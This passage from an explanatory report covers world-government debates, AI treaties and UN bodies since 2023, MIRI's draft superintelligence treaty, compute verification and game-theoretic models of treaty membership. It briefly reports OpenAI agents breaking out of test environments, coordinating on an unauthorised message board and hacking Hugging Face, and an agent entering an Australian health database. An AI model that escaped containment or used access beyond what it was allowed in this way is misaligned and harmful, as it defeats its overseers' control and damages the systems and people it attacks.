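The hardest problem is a superpower that stays out. The other twelve states could threaten Rhode Island's trade because Rhode Island needed them much more than they needed it. A union of small and medium-sized states could not credibly do the same to the United States or China. Advocates reply that the members would still gain from their shared laboratory and bargain better together, and that the union would remain open until the superpowers saw the benefit of joining. These may be good reasons for small states to cooperate, but several American companies each spend more than $15 billion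 a year on data centres, so the laboratory would struggle to offer either superpower something it lacked.

The campaigners also point to the International Criminal Court, which governments created with strong support from non-governmental organisations, including the World Federalist Movement. A conference in Rome adopted its statute in 1998 by 120 votes to 7, and ratification by any 60 states was enough to bring it into force. The court opened in 2002 without the United States, China or Russia, and has convicted several leaders of armed groups in Africa. In 2023 it issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin, who has not been arrested. Willing states can therefore still found a working institution through a convention, but this one has not bound the most powerful states.

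The Coalition cites a survey in which 77 per cent of American voters supported a strong international AI treaty. That is well above the 54 per cent who favoured world government in 1946, but neither figure measures what voters would give up in return.

### A government nobody can leave

People who dislike their government can now sometimes move abroad, compare their lives with those of foreigners, or get outside help. If a convention succeeded, every great power joined, and the resulting world government became a tyranny, people would lose these options.

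In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant thought that reason pointed towards a state of all nations, but that states would not accept one and that a single power ruling over everyone would be worse than separate states. He argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so such a power would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. He preferred a voluntary federation of free republics that renounced war with one another.

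The economist Bryan Caplan worries that a world government could become a tyranny that never collapses. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he argues that past totalitarian regimes weakened partly because their subjects and officials could see richer, freer countries abroad, and because new leaders sometimes abandoned the founders' ideas. Under a world government there would be no foreign countries to compare with, and surveillance and longer lives for rulers could remove the other weaknesses. He guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. The mechanism is plausible, and advanced AI would make surveillance much cheaper than it was in 2008.

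Guerreschi acknowledges that some people would rather gamble on superintelligence than risk a treaty that ends in dictatorship. The association's answer is to give the new body only the powers that states and citizens cannot safely exercise themselves, to divide those powers, and to hold new constitutional conventions at regular intervals. It proposed this in a submission to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had invited designs for world bodies to govern AI.

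Even a narrow mandate may need broad powers. An agency that must find every dangerous training run would have to watch data centres in every country, and whoever controlled that surveillance could use it for other purposes. The American federal government began with a short list of powers and greatly expanded them.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney offers a more developed answer in *Bounding Power* (2007). He argues that republics have a third arrangement besides anarchy, where nobody restrains the states, and hierarchy, where a central ruler does. In this arrangement, which he calls "negarchy", the members restrain both one another and the centre. His main example is the United States before the Civil War. The states gave up their independent foreign policies, but the federal army was tiny and most armed men belonged to state militias, so neither the centre nor any one state could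 easily conquer the rest.

For nuclear weapons, this means states would restrain themselves through mutual inspection and dismantling, without handing the weapons to a world government. It is a better safeguard than Clark and Sohn's world army, because a central body without bombs cannot threaten anyone with them. But such a weak centre would also struggle to stop a powerful violator. Deudney's own example, the American Union, broke down in 1861 and survived only because the federal government raised an enormous army.

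The right to leave protects members against an authority that turns bad, but it also allows exits like North Korea's from the NPT. Inspections that continued after withdrawal would make such exits less useful, if the departing state let the inspectors in.

### Is a world state inevitable?

Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, thinks states will eventually consent. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), he argues that two forces push the world toward a single state. Better weapons make war more destructive, which gives states more reason to accept a common authority. People and states also struggle for recognition as equals, and those who are denied it keep fighting until they get it. He expects separate states to form first a society with rules, then a wider society that rejects war, then a system of collective security, and finally one body with a monopoly on legitimate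 force. Wendt expects this to take perhaps a century or two. He also thinks a world empire would be unstable because the people it subordinated would keep demanding recognition, which partly answers Caplan.

Vaughn Shannon replied in 2005 that the theory leaves too little room for choice, since leaders can refuse to take the next step or reverse earlier ones. The desire for recognition also breaks states up. The UN had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because colonised peoples wanted governments of their own, and many of them regard sovereignty as the recognition they fought for. Highly destructive weapons could also end the system of states before it unites. Even if Wendt is right, a world state may arrive many decades after a technology that makes one necessary.

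## Frontier AI: the treaties and bodies attempted since 2023

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. A handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build them, so the US and Chinese governments could together regulate most of the work. Both sent representatives to Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union declared that such systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Since then, states have written one binding convention, signed an agreement to found a new organisation, and set up a scientific panel and a discussion forum at the United Nations. None of these limits how powerful an AI system a country or company may build.

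| Body or text | Who takes part | What binds them | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Signatories include the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU | Human rights duties, once in force and ratified | Amendments need every party's acceptance |
| UN scientific panel (2025) | 40 experts | Nothing | The experts write reports |
| UN Global Dialogue (2025) | Open to all UN members | Nothing | The co-chairs write a summary |
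| World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | 38 founding members, including China and Russia | A founding agreement centred on cooperation | Consultation among equals, as China describes it |
| US-China incident channel (2026) | The two governments | A political promise to communicate | Both must agree |
| Paris Declaration (2026) | Nine governments and nine companies | Political promises | No procedure |

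### A human rights convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, produced the binding text. Its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Council of Europe, 2024) opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed that day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. Parties must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for example by assessing risks and letting people contest decisions made about them.

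The convention needs only five ratifications to take effect, three of them from Council of Europe members, so no single state can block it. But no signatory had ratified it by June 2025, when national governments received the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), part of a proposal for the EU to join.

The convention leaves out most of what worries people about frontier AI. It does not cover national defence or most research before a system's release, and a party need not apply it to work that protects national security. Each state chooses whether to apply the convention's duties to private companies or to deal with those companies through "other appropriate measures". Private companies develop nearly all frontier AI, so a government could ratify the convention and barely change how it treats them. China took no part in the negotiations and could join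 only if every existing party agreed to invite it.

### A panel and a forum at the United Nations

The General Assembly created both UN bodies in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which covers only non-military uses of AI. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals and assess evidence without prescribing policy. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members by an overwhelming vote despite a strong American objection, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). No state has a veto in the Assembly, so the United States could not block the panel. It also had little reason to try harder, because the panel's reports impose no obligations.

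In September 2026 the panel described a serious incident from that July, in which AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) recounts the incident and reports that 128 of 194 speakers in September's General Debate mentioned AI, up from five delegations four years earlier.

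The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session over two days in Geneva in July 2026. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September, in which protecting children from AI was a recurring theme. The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is supposed to work towards common understandings on priorities. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) says the Dialogue has a legitimacy that smaller meetings lack, but acknowledges that including everyone makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum that all participants will accept.

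### The organisation in Shanghai

In July 2025, China proposed a new intergovernmental body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries among the founders. Eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

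China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, Xinhua reported. Three days later, the foreign ministry said China was the first to ratify and that there were now 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported.

WAICO asks little of its members. A July report in Yicai describes it as a platform for exchange that will not place unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development. Its priority is to help developing countries get access to AI through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It will also match countries that need AI systems with suppliers, encourage open-source projects, and support the UN's role in governing AI. The agreement sets out a decision procedure, and members are to act on the basis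 of sovereign equality and consultation. That sounds closer to consensus than to majority voting, but the wording is not conclusive.

WAICO resembles Intelsat more than the IAEA because it offers a service instead of imposing a restraint. This probably helped it gather members quickly. It also makes China's early ratification weak evidence that Beijing would accept limits on its own companies.

WAICO membership does not stop a country from working with others. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai and two months later endorsed a European call for stronger oversight of frontier models. Georgia has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe's convention. A later treaty could therefore draw on both groups of states.

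### What governments asked for in September 2026

The incidents of that summer led some leaders to ask for more. On 21 September, Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), signed by leaders or ministers of twenty states and the president of the European Commission. The states included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China.

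The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, describes this as a call for binding international oversight, but a state that endorses it promises only to explore the idea, and the institution would convene governments without the power to give them orders.

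Singapore went further on 26 September, when its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that governments should consider a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention sets out principles and a standing organisation, and leaves detailed limits to later agreements, as the 1992 climate convention did. Balakrishnan also suggested an institution that would do for AI some of what the International Telecommunication Union and the IAEA do in their fields. Singapore thinks it is too late to ask for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models.

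A framework convention on AI would be easy to join, but it would postpone the difficult ratification to a later stage. Although nearly every state is a party to the climate convention, the United States did not ratify the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which added binding limits on emissions. The delay could still be worthwhile if the organisation had built up trusted inspectors and agreed ways to measure risk by the time states had to decide on binding limits.

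### Washington and Beijing

On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. France, which held the presidency, argued that the subject belongs before the Council because AI makes it easier to get cyber, biological and chemical expertise that can be used for harm. If the Council determined that AI posed a threat to the peace, it could order every state to outlaw private misuse, as it did for weapons of mass destruction in 2004. But it could not limit what American or Chinese developers build if either government vetoed the resolution.

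Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the meeting that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation reports that China took the opposite position in reply. China risks little by supporting UN governance while the United States opposes it, so the speeches do not show how China would respond to a treaty with inspectors.

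Balakrishnan gave one reason to expect resistance. In a conversation reported by Garekar, the minister said that China missed the industrial revolution, suffered more than a century of humiliation as a result, and does not intend to miss this one. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that President Trump has said beating China is the main thing that matters in AI.

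The two governments nevertheless made a small deal at a summit in Washington that same week. They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold talks on risks and benefits, with a meeting due in November. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But as Berkowitz points out, they left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

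The obvious precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to in June 1963, less than two months before they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Both agreements followed from the fear caused by the Cuban missile crisis, so the hotline did not produce the treaty. But it shows that rivals can set up a channel quickly when each fears an accident, because neither has to give up weapons or admit inspectors.

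### Companies sign beside governments

In November France gathered a smaller group. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) on 9 November. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

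Policymakers, researchers and developers committed to creating a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to have ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

Two of the leading American developers thus made promises to foreign governments that their own government had not made. A treaty cannot secure such promises, since it binds a company only through a state that ratifies it. But the companies can drop the promises at any time. Under the declaration, they must meet the standards that national authorities set or recognise, so a company in a country with weak rules has promised little. Even on reporting incidents, the signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation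 mechanism would help".

### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

Governments have been negotiating over one military use of AI, autonomous weapons, since 2014. These weapons select and attack targets without further human action. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties, which numbered 128 in 2024, decide by consensus.

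In December 2021 the convention's review conference could not agree to start negotiating a treaty, with Russia, India and the United States among the opponents. Two years later the parties gave a group of government experts the more modest task of formulating the elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding, and reporting to the next review conference in November 2026. The experts had to agree on the elements by consensus, so a single state could block even this preliminary step.

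The General Assembly, by contrast, does not require consensus. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, and a year later it approved further consultations by 166 to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. Most states clearly want some kind of rule. They could write a treaty outside the CCW, as other states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 after CCW talks disappointed them. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties and would probably stay out of this one.

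The talks are a discouraging precedent for frontier AI. They concern a narrower technology, and humanitarian law already restricts how armies may use it. Yet a dozen years of discussion under a consensus rule had not produced even a mandate to negotiate a binding text by the time the experts were due to report.

### A draft treaty without a veto

Several private groups have drafted the kind of treaty that governments have avoided. The most detailed is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It), which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with current methods, it will kill everyone. By superintelligence they mean AI able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. The drafters offer the text as an illustration and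 admit that they are not well versed in international law.

Parties would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure computing effort. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used about 20 times as much, according to independent estimates. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need approval from a new International Superintelligence Agency, with approval automatic if the agency did not respond within thirty days. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be moved to a declared and monitored site within 120 days.

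The chip limit makes the training limit harder to evade. An H100 performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so 16 of them would need two years at full speed to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and much longer in practice. The same chips could reach 10<sup>22</sup> in about a week. A group of chips small enough to escape monitoring could therefore complete a run that its owner should have reported, but would struggle to complete one that the treaty bans.

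The agency's executive council would have 15 members. As on the Security Council, the five permanent members would each hold a seat and the other states would elect ten more, but no member would have a veto. A majority of the council could order a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, so eight elected members could send inspectors to an American or Chinese data centre even if all five permanent members voted against it. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours.

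The draft leaves the host country one way to obstruct an inspection, which is to reject the officials on the team. Both the host and the state that requested the inspection must approve them. The agency would keep lists of acceptable inspectors to prevent delay, but a determined government could still object to names until the evidence was gone. The council could order no more than 20 inspections a year in any one country, although a majority could raise that limit.

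Technical limits could change quickly. In urgent cases the agency's director-general, acting alone, could alter the training threshold for thirty days, after which the council would have to approve the change. The council would seek consensus for 24 hours and then decide by a majority of those present and voting. Two thirds of the council make a quorum, so as few as six votes could tighten a limit for every member. The Montreal Protocol similarly separates adjustments from amendments, though no ozone adjustment has passed on so few votes.

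Every party would have to accept any change to the treaty's purposes or voting rules. If the council recommended such a change, silence for 90 days would count as acceptance, but a single rejection would defeat it. Every state could therefore veto these changes, even though no state could veto the council's daily decisions. This would protect a reluctant power from losing its safeguards later, but would also make a badly designed council very hard to repair.

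The book's draft has no article on entry into force. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, every negotiating state would have to consent before the treaty bound anyone. Holdouts could therefore block it, as they have blocked the nuclear test ban, and more states would be able to do so. MIRI's other draft specifies that the United States and China must join, but it requires their council to act unanimously, which gives each a veto that the book's draft avoids.

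### Outsiders and leavers

The book's treaty would let members sell AI chips and chip-making machines to each other under the agency's supervision, but the agency would normally refuse sales to non-members. This is a stronger version of the ozone treaty's trade bans, because almost every modern economy wants the chips and only a few companies can make the best ones.

If trade pressure failed, members could use force. If credible evidence showed that any state, party or not, was trying to build superintelligence, a member could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. These "protective actions" would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, except in emergencies. A member could act first and have the council review it afterwards. The other members would agree not to treat such an attack as aggression.

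A non-member would not have agreed to this. The draft bases the right to strike on Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article covers self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading. The Charter overrides other treaties, so members could not make an unlawful strike lawful by agreeing among themselves. A state that joined because others had threatened to bomb it might also argue that its ratification was void. The drafters would reply that the law of self-defence was not written for a machine that could kill everyone. If they are right about the danger, many governments would probably find that persuasive, even if lawyers did not.

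However, a coalition that could threaten a small country's data centre could hardly threaten one in the United States or China, the holdouts that would matter most, because both have nuclear weapons. The treaty is therefore as voluntary for them as any other.

A member could leave by giving twelve months' notice and claiming that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The wording of that claim comes from the NPT, which requires only three months' notice. During the year, the departing state would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under inspection. This requirement is a direct response to exits like North Korea's. It would work on a government that honoured its remaining obligations, but one that wanted superintelligence enough to leave might expel the inspectors, and the draft would then rely on force.

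### Conditional pauses and an IAEA for AI

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025, would require less at first. Companies could keep developing AI, but above a set amount of computing power they would have to pass audits of their models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if the risks became unacceptable.

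A government that doubts the danger gives up little by ratifying such a treaty, because it expects never to have to pause. The treaty might therefore attract states that would reject a ban. The difficulty would come later, if auditors told the leading country to stop just as its companies were about to gain most. The outcome would then depend on whether the other institutes could order a pause against the judgement of that country's own institute. Giving them that power would give the leading country a reason not to ratify, but withholding it would leave that country with a veto when the treaty matters most.

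In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made the best-known proposal for an "IAEA for superintelligence". They wanted an international authority that could inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and restrict how companies deploy their systems. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea the next month but noted that only member states could create such an agency.

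The comparison with the IAEA overstates that agency's powers. The IAEA does not license reactors or tell countries what they may build, and it relies on the Security Council for enforcement. An AI agency designed the same way would send a dispute about an American or Chinese laboratory to a body where both governments hold vetoes. OpenAI's leaders were describing something closer to the 1946 plan for an authority with direct power over dangerous nuclear work.

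Robert Trager and colleagues suggested a milder form in 2023. Their international organisation would certify countries instead of companies, by checking whether each government enforced common safety standards. Members could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries or to export chips to them. Civil aviation already works somewhat like this, since the international aviation agency audits the governments that regulate airlines. The scheme needs no inspectors inside laboratories, which should make it easier to ratify. But its penalty depends on large markets being willing to shut out uncertified countries, and few could withstand losing trade with the United States or China.

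### Why AI is harder to safeguard than plutonium

Each of these designs borrows from nuclear treaties, so it matters how closely AI resembles nuclear material. The resemblance is strongest for advanced AI chips, which are physical objects that a few factories make with machines from even fewer suppliers. Large data centres also draw enough power and give off enough heat for satellites to detect. An agency could count chips and track them from the factory, much as inspectors track uranium. Supply may even be easier to control, because many countries have uranium but very few can make the best chips.

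It is much harder to see what the chips are doing, because the same processors can run a hospital's software or train a forbidden model. The book's draft proposes cameras, power measurements, devices on the chips, limits on the connections between them, and spot checks in which the agency reruns a declared computation to check the result. If these measures did not give enough assurance, the owners would have to switch the chips off. A similar difficulty with reactor fuel led the American consultants of 1946 to prefer ownership to inspection.

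Inspectors can weigh plutonium and notice when some is missing, but they cannot detect a copied AI model this way because the original file stays in place. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, no agency can collect all the copies. Safeguards on AI therefore have to work mainly before and during training, while nuclear safeguards can track material for decades after it is produced.

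The amount of computation that counts as dangerous also keeps falling. The IAEA has long treated eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and it has little physical reason to revise the figure. But AI researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would have to fall to an eighth of its size within two years to keep out the same models. For this reason, the book's draft also restricts research into better training methods, which would mean monitoring scientists and what they publish and would go further than any nuclear treaty.

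Ordinary treaty procedure is too slow for AI, since even tacit acceptance of new shipping rules can take two years. A fixed limit on AI training could be badly out of date before the treaty containing it took effect. The ability to change limits without new ratifications was convenient for the ozone treaty, but it seems nearly essential for AI. It is also the power that states expecting to be outvoted will be most reluctant to grant.

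Inspecting AI raises the old conflict between transparency and security in a new form, because an inspector might copy a model, and the copy would work as well as the original. The book's draft would let the agency demand copies of models still in training, so a spy on its staff could give a rival the results of a project that cost billions. The drafters recognise this risk and want verification to reveal as little as possible, but they leave the methods for engineers to develop later.

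### Who should go first

Advocates of a universal body point out that AI incidents cross borders. On the day the Security Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. Frontier models can damage systems in countries that will never build one, and a forum open to all countries gives them a say. A universal body would also make it harder for companies to move to a country without rules. The UN's own bodies show the drawback of this approach, since they gained wide participation by making no binding decisions.

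Those who favor starting with the United States and China reply that agreement among the other 191 UN members achieves little if these two keep racing. Two governments can also agree on a text faster than 193 can, and these two can build on their new incident channel. But they could not enforce a ban alone, because they would need help from Taiwan and the Netherlands to control the chip supply, and a developer could move to any country with enough electricity. Governments that had no part in writing the rules might reasonably ask why they should enforce them.

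A coalition of willing states could start at once, as the Paris signatories did. Its members can agree on tests, share incident reports and make access to their markets conditional on safety standards. The proposals for an international AI project modelled on Intelsat and for a constituent assembly also begin with a small group. A coalition could develop methods that a wider treaty later adopts, and it gains influence if foreign companies need its customers. It has far less power over a model that a company develops and uses only inside its own laboratories. The book's argument also implies that a coalition cannot wait for others to join if one outsider can end the world in the meantime.

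The American government opposes any global authority over AI. Kratsios told the Security Council in 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over the technology. Supporters of this view fear that a global authority would slow useful research, give influence to authoritarian governments and entrench today's rules in a field that changes every few months. They can point to the other sections of this history, in which large institutions often struggled to correct their mistakes. National regulators can act faster, and governments can still make narrow agreements where their interests coincide, as Washington and Beijing did in September.

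That case is strongest for harms that a country can contain or repair by itself. It is weaker for the Australian database, which an American company's agent entered from abroad, and weakest for a system that nobody could shut down. The objection that an authority might abuse its power also applies to a national government with sole control of such a system.

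## Why some treaties gained every state they needed and others did not

For each case, the table shows which states could refuse to join, which could block later decisions, what moved reluctant states, and whether a great power ever had to follow a rule it had opposed.

| Case | Who could stay out | Who could block decisions afterwards | What moved holdouts | Great power bound against its will? |
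|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Anyone except the five permanent members, whose refusal would have stopped the Charter | Each of the five | The wish to belong to a body that included all the great powers | No |
| Baruch Plan | Nobody whose participation was essential | No state on punishment, as proposed | Nothing that either side offered | Never created |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Anyone except Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States | Each permanent Security Council member, on enforcement | Alliances, suppliers' conditions and threats | No; five states kept their bombs |
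| Chemical weapons | Anyone, once 65 had joined | No single state | Trade limits and a fixed starting date | Members outvoted Russia but compelled it to do nothing |
| Nuclear test ban | None of 44 named states | Not in force | Nothing so far, for nine states | No |
| Nuclear weapons ban | Anyone, once 50 had joined | No single state, if members vote | Nothing, for nuclear-armed states | No |
| Ozone | Anyone, once states with two thirds of consumption had joined | No single state | Trade bans and a fund | No recorded case |
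| Shipping rules | Any state | A third of the parties, or those with half the tonnage | Port inspections | China, on ship design in 2011 |
| European Union | Any state, but members must all ratify treaty changes | Any member on foreign policy and tax; larger groups on most laws | Market access and concessions | Britain, on farm prices in 1982 |
| Intelsat | Any state | The United States until 1973, then only with allies | Access to the network | The United States accepted that risk |
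| US Constitution | Any four of thirteen states | Varied by subject | Fear of isolation and a trade threat | No great power took part |
| World Trade Organization | Any state | Every member, on new rules | Market access | The United States, on steel in 2003 |
| AI agreements since 2023 | Any state | Little to block, since few decisions bind | The texts ask for little | No |

Great powers have followed rules they opposed on farm prices, ship design and trade, but none of these cases involved a weapon they wanted to keep. The clearest example is a steel dispute that the economist Scott Barrett (2008) describes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*. The United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002 and kept them after losing before a WTO panel and again on appeal. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit, less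 than a year before a presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones began. The United States never considered leaving the WTO, because the other members could then have denied it the terms on which they trade with each other.

Barrett contrasts this with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. A climate treaty needs members, compliance and deep cuts in emissions, but negotiators can often get one of these by giving up another. After the United States refused to ratify Kyoto, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for the carbon their land absorbed before they would join. Kyoto gained members by requiring less of them, but Canada's emissions in 2005 were still about 30 per cent above its target.

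### Ten states and a costly restraint

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, worked out how many members a treaty can have when nobody can force states to join. Suppose each of ten identical states can restrain itself, for instance by closing a polluting industry. Restraint costs a state 3.5 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1. A state that restrained itself alone would lose 2.5, so none does. If all ten did, each would gain 6.5, for a total of 65.

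Now suppose the states form a treaty. Its members decide together whether to restrain themselves, while each outsider decides alone and never chooses restraint. With three members, each would get 3 minus 3.5, or -0.5, so they would be better off doing nothing. With four, each would get 0.5, so they go ahead. The six outsiders give up nothing and get 4 each, which brings the total for all ten states to 26.

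With four members, no state gains by joining or leaving. If a member left, the other three would stop restraining themselves, and it would get 0 instead of 0.5. An outsider that joined would get 1.5 instead of 4. The stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit, which here is 3.5 divided by 1. Changing the benefit while keeping the cost at 3.5 gives Barrett's most discouraging result.

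| Benefit to each state | Stable members | Total gain with those members | Total gain if all ten joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 2 | 2 | 33 | 165 |

Nearly every state joins a treaty when there is little to gain from it. When restraint is very valuable, few join, because two states gain enough by restraining themselves together that the others can safely leave it to them. In Barrett's extreme example, each state that restrains itself loses 149 and gives each of the 150 states, itself included, a benefit of 1. All 150 join, and each ends up with a net gain of 1.

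States that deal with each other repeatedly might threaten to abandon a treaty for good if any member left, but Barrett argues that they would not carry out the threat. If one of ten members left, the other nine would each get a payoff of 5.5 by continuing and nothing by stopping. A state thinking of leaving would know that the others could meet, agree to overlook its defection and carry on.

In a related model set out by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, states choose how much to cut pollution. In its example with ten countries, three join, which raises the total gain from 38,000 to 57,200, out of a possible 200,000. These numbers are illustrative, since real states differ in size and in what they want. Under other assumptions about costs, large coalitions can survive even when the gains are large. The models are therefore more useful for explaining why states stay out of a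 treaty they approve of than for predicting how many will.

Barrett also concludes that cheating is a smaller problem than refusal to join. A member can gain no more by cheating than by leaving, so a treaty that deters members from leaving also deters them from cheating. This holds only if other members notice the cheating, and Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from inspectors for years.

### Minimum numbers and trade penalties

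If the treaty in the example needs at least ten ratifications to take effect, each state knows that its refusal would stop the treaty, so it compares 6.5 with nothing and joins. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (2009) treats the minimum as something governments choose, and examines why they would constrain themselves this way when they know they will be tempted to free-ride.

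Again, the states may not hold to the minimum they set. If nine states had ratified and one had not, the nine would gain by lowering the minimum and starting without the tenth, so the tenth could wait for them to do so. The model also assumes that every state prefers the treaty to no treaty, but some of the 44 states whose ratification the nuclear test ban requires did not.

Trade penalties change the choice more reliably. If each member restricts trade with outsiders in a way that lowers every outsider's payoff by 0.5, then with six members an outsider still gets a benefit of 6 but loses 3 from the restrictions.

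| Members already in | An outsider gets | A state that joins gets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

Once more than five states have joined, each remaining state gains by joining, and membership grows to ten. With fewer members, the treaty can still get stuck at four. Requiring at least six ratifications for the treaty to take effect solves this, because no state is bound until enough others have joined. The ozone treaty combined such a minimum with trade restrictions on non-members. *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, from Inside Climate News, describes how the market open to non-members shrank as others joined, until staying out made little sense.

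The example assumes that penalties cost nothing to impose. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett 2000) points out that a country that stops buying from another also hurts itself, so outsiders may doubt that it will go through with it. The threat was credible for ozone because production of the banned chemicals would otherwise have moved to non-members, which gave members their own reasons to restrict the trade. A similar threat is harder to make for carbon, because making almost any product releases some, and customs officers cannot easily work out how much was released in making each one.

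Economists disagree about how well the ozone method would work for other subjects. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) finds that an embargo can secure full membership under some conditions but be unnecessary, useless or harmful under others, depending partly on how much the countries differ. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) concludes that linking trade to a shared goal can at best create a situation where each state wants to do what the others do. A large holdout can also retaliate, as the United States did when it threatened supporters of the shipping carbon price with tariffs.

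### When one refusal ruins everything

In the pollution example, every act of restraint helps a little, but under a ban on a sufficiently dangerous weapon, one state that builds it may cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint. Suppose each of the ten states gets 10 if all of them restrain themselves, and nothing if even one does not. A state that restrains itself still loses 3.5.

No state can free ride, because the benefit disappears if any state stays out. Joining is worth 6.5 and refusing is worth nothing, so every state should join if it expects the others to. But each state has to trust all the others. If it thinks that each of the other nine is 95 per cent likely to comply, and that their decisions are independent, the chance that all nine comply is 63 per cent, and joining is worth 2.8 on average. At 85 per cent each, the chance falls to 23 per cent, and joining loses 1.2 on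 average. Inspection is much more valuable here than in the pollution case, because even modest doubts about each state make it much less likely that all of them will comply.

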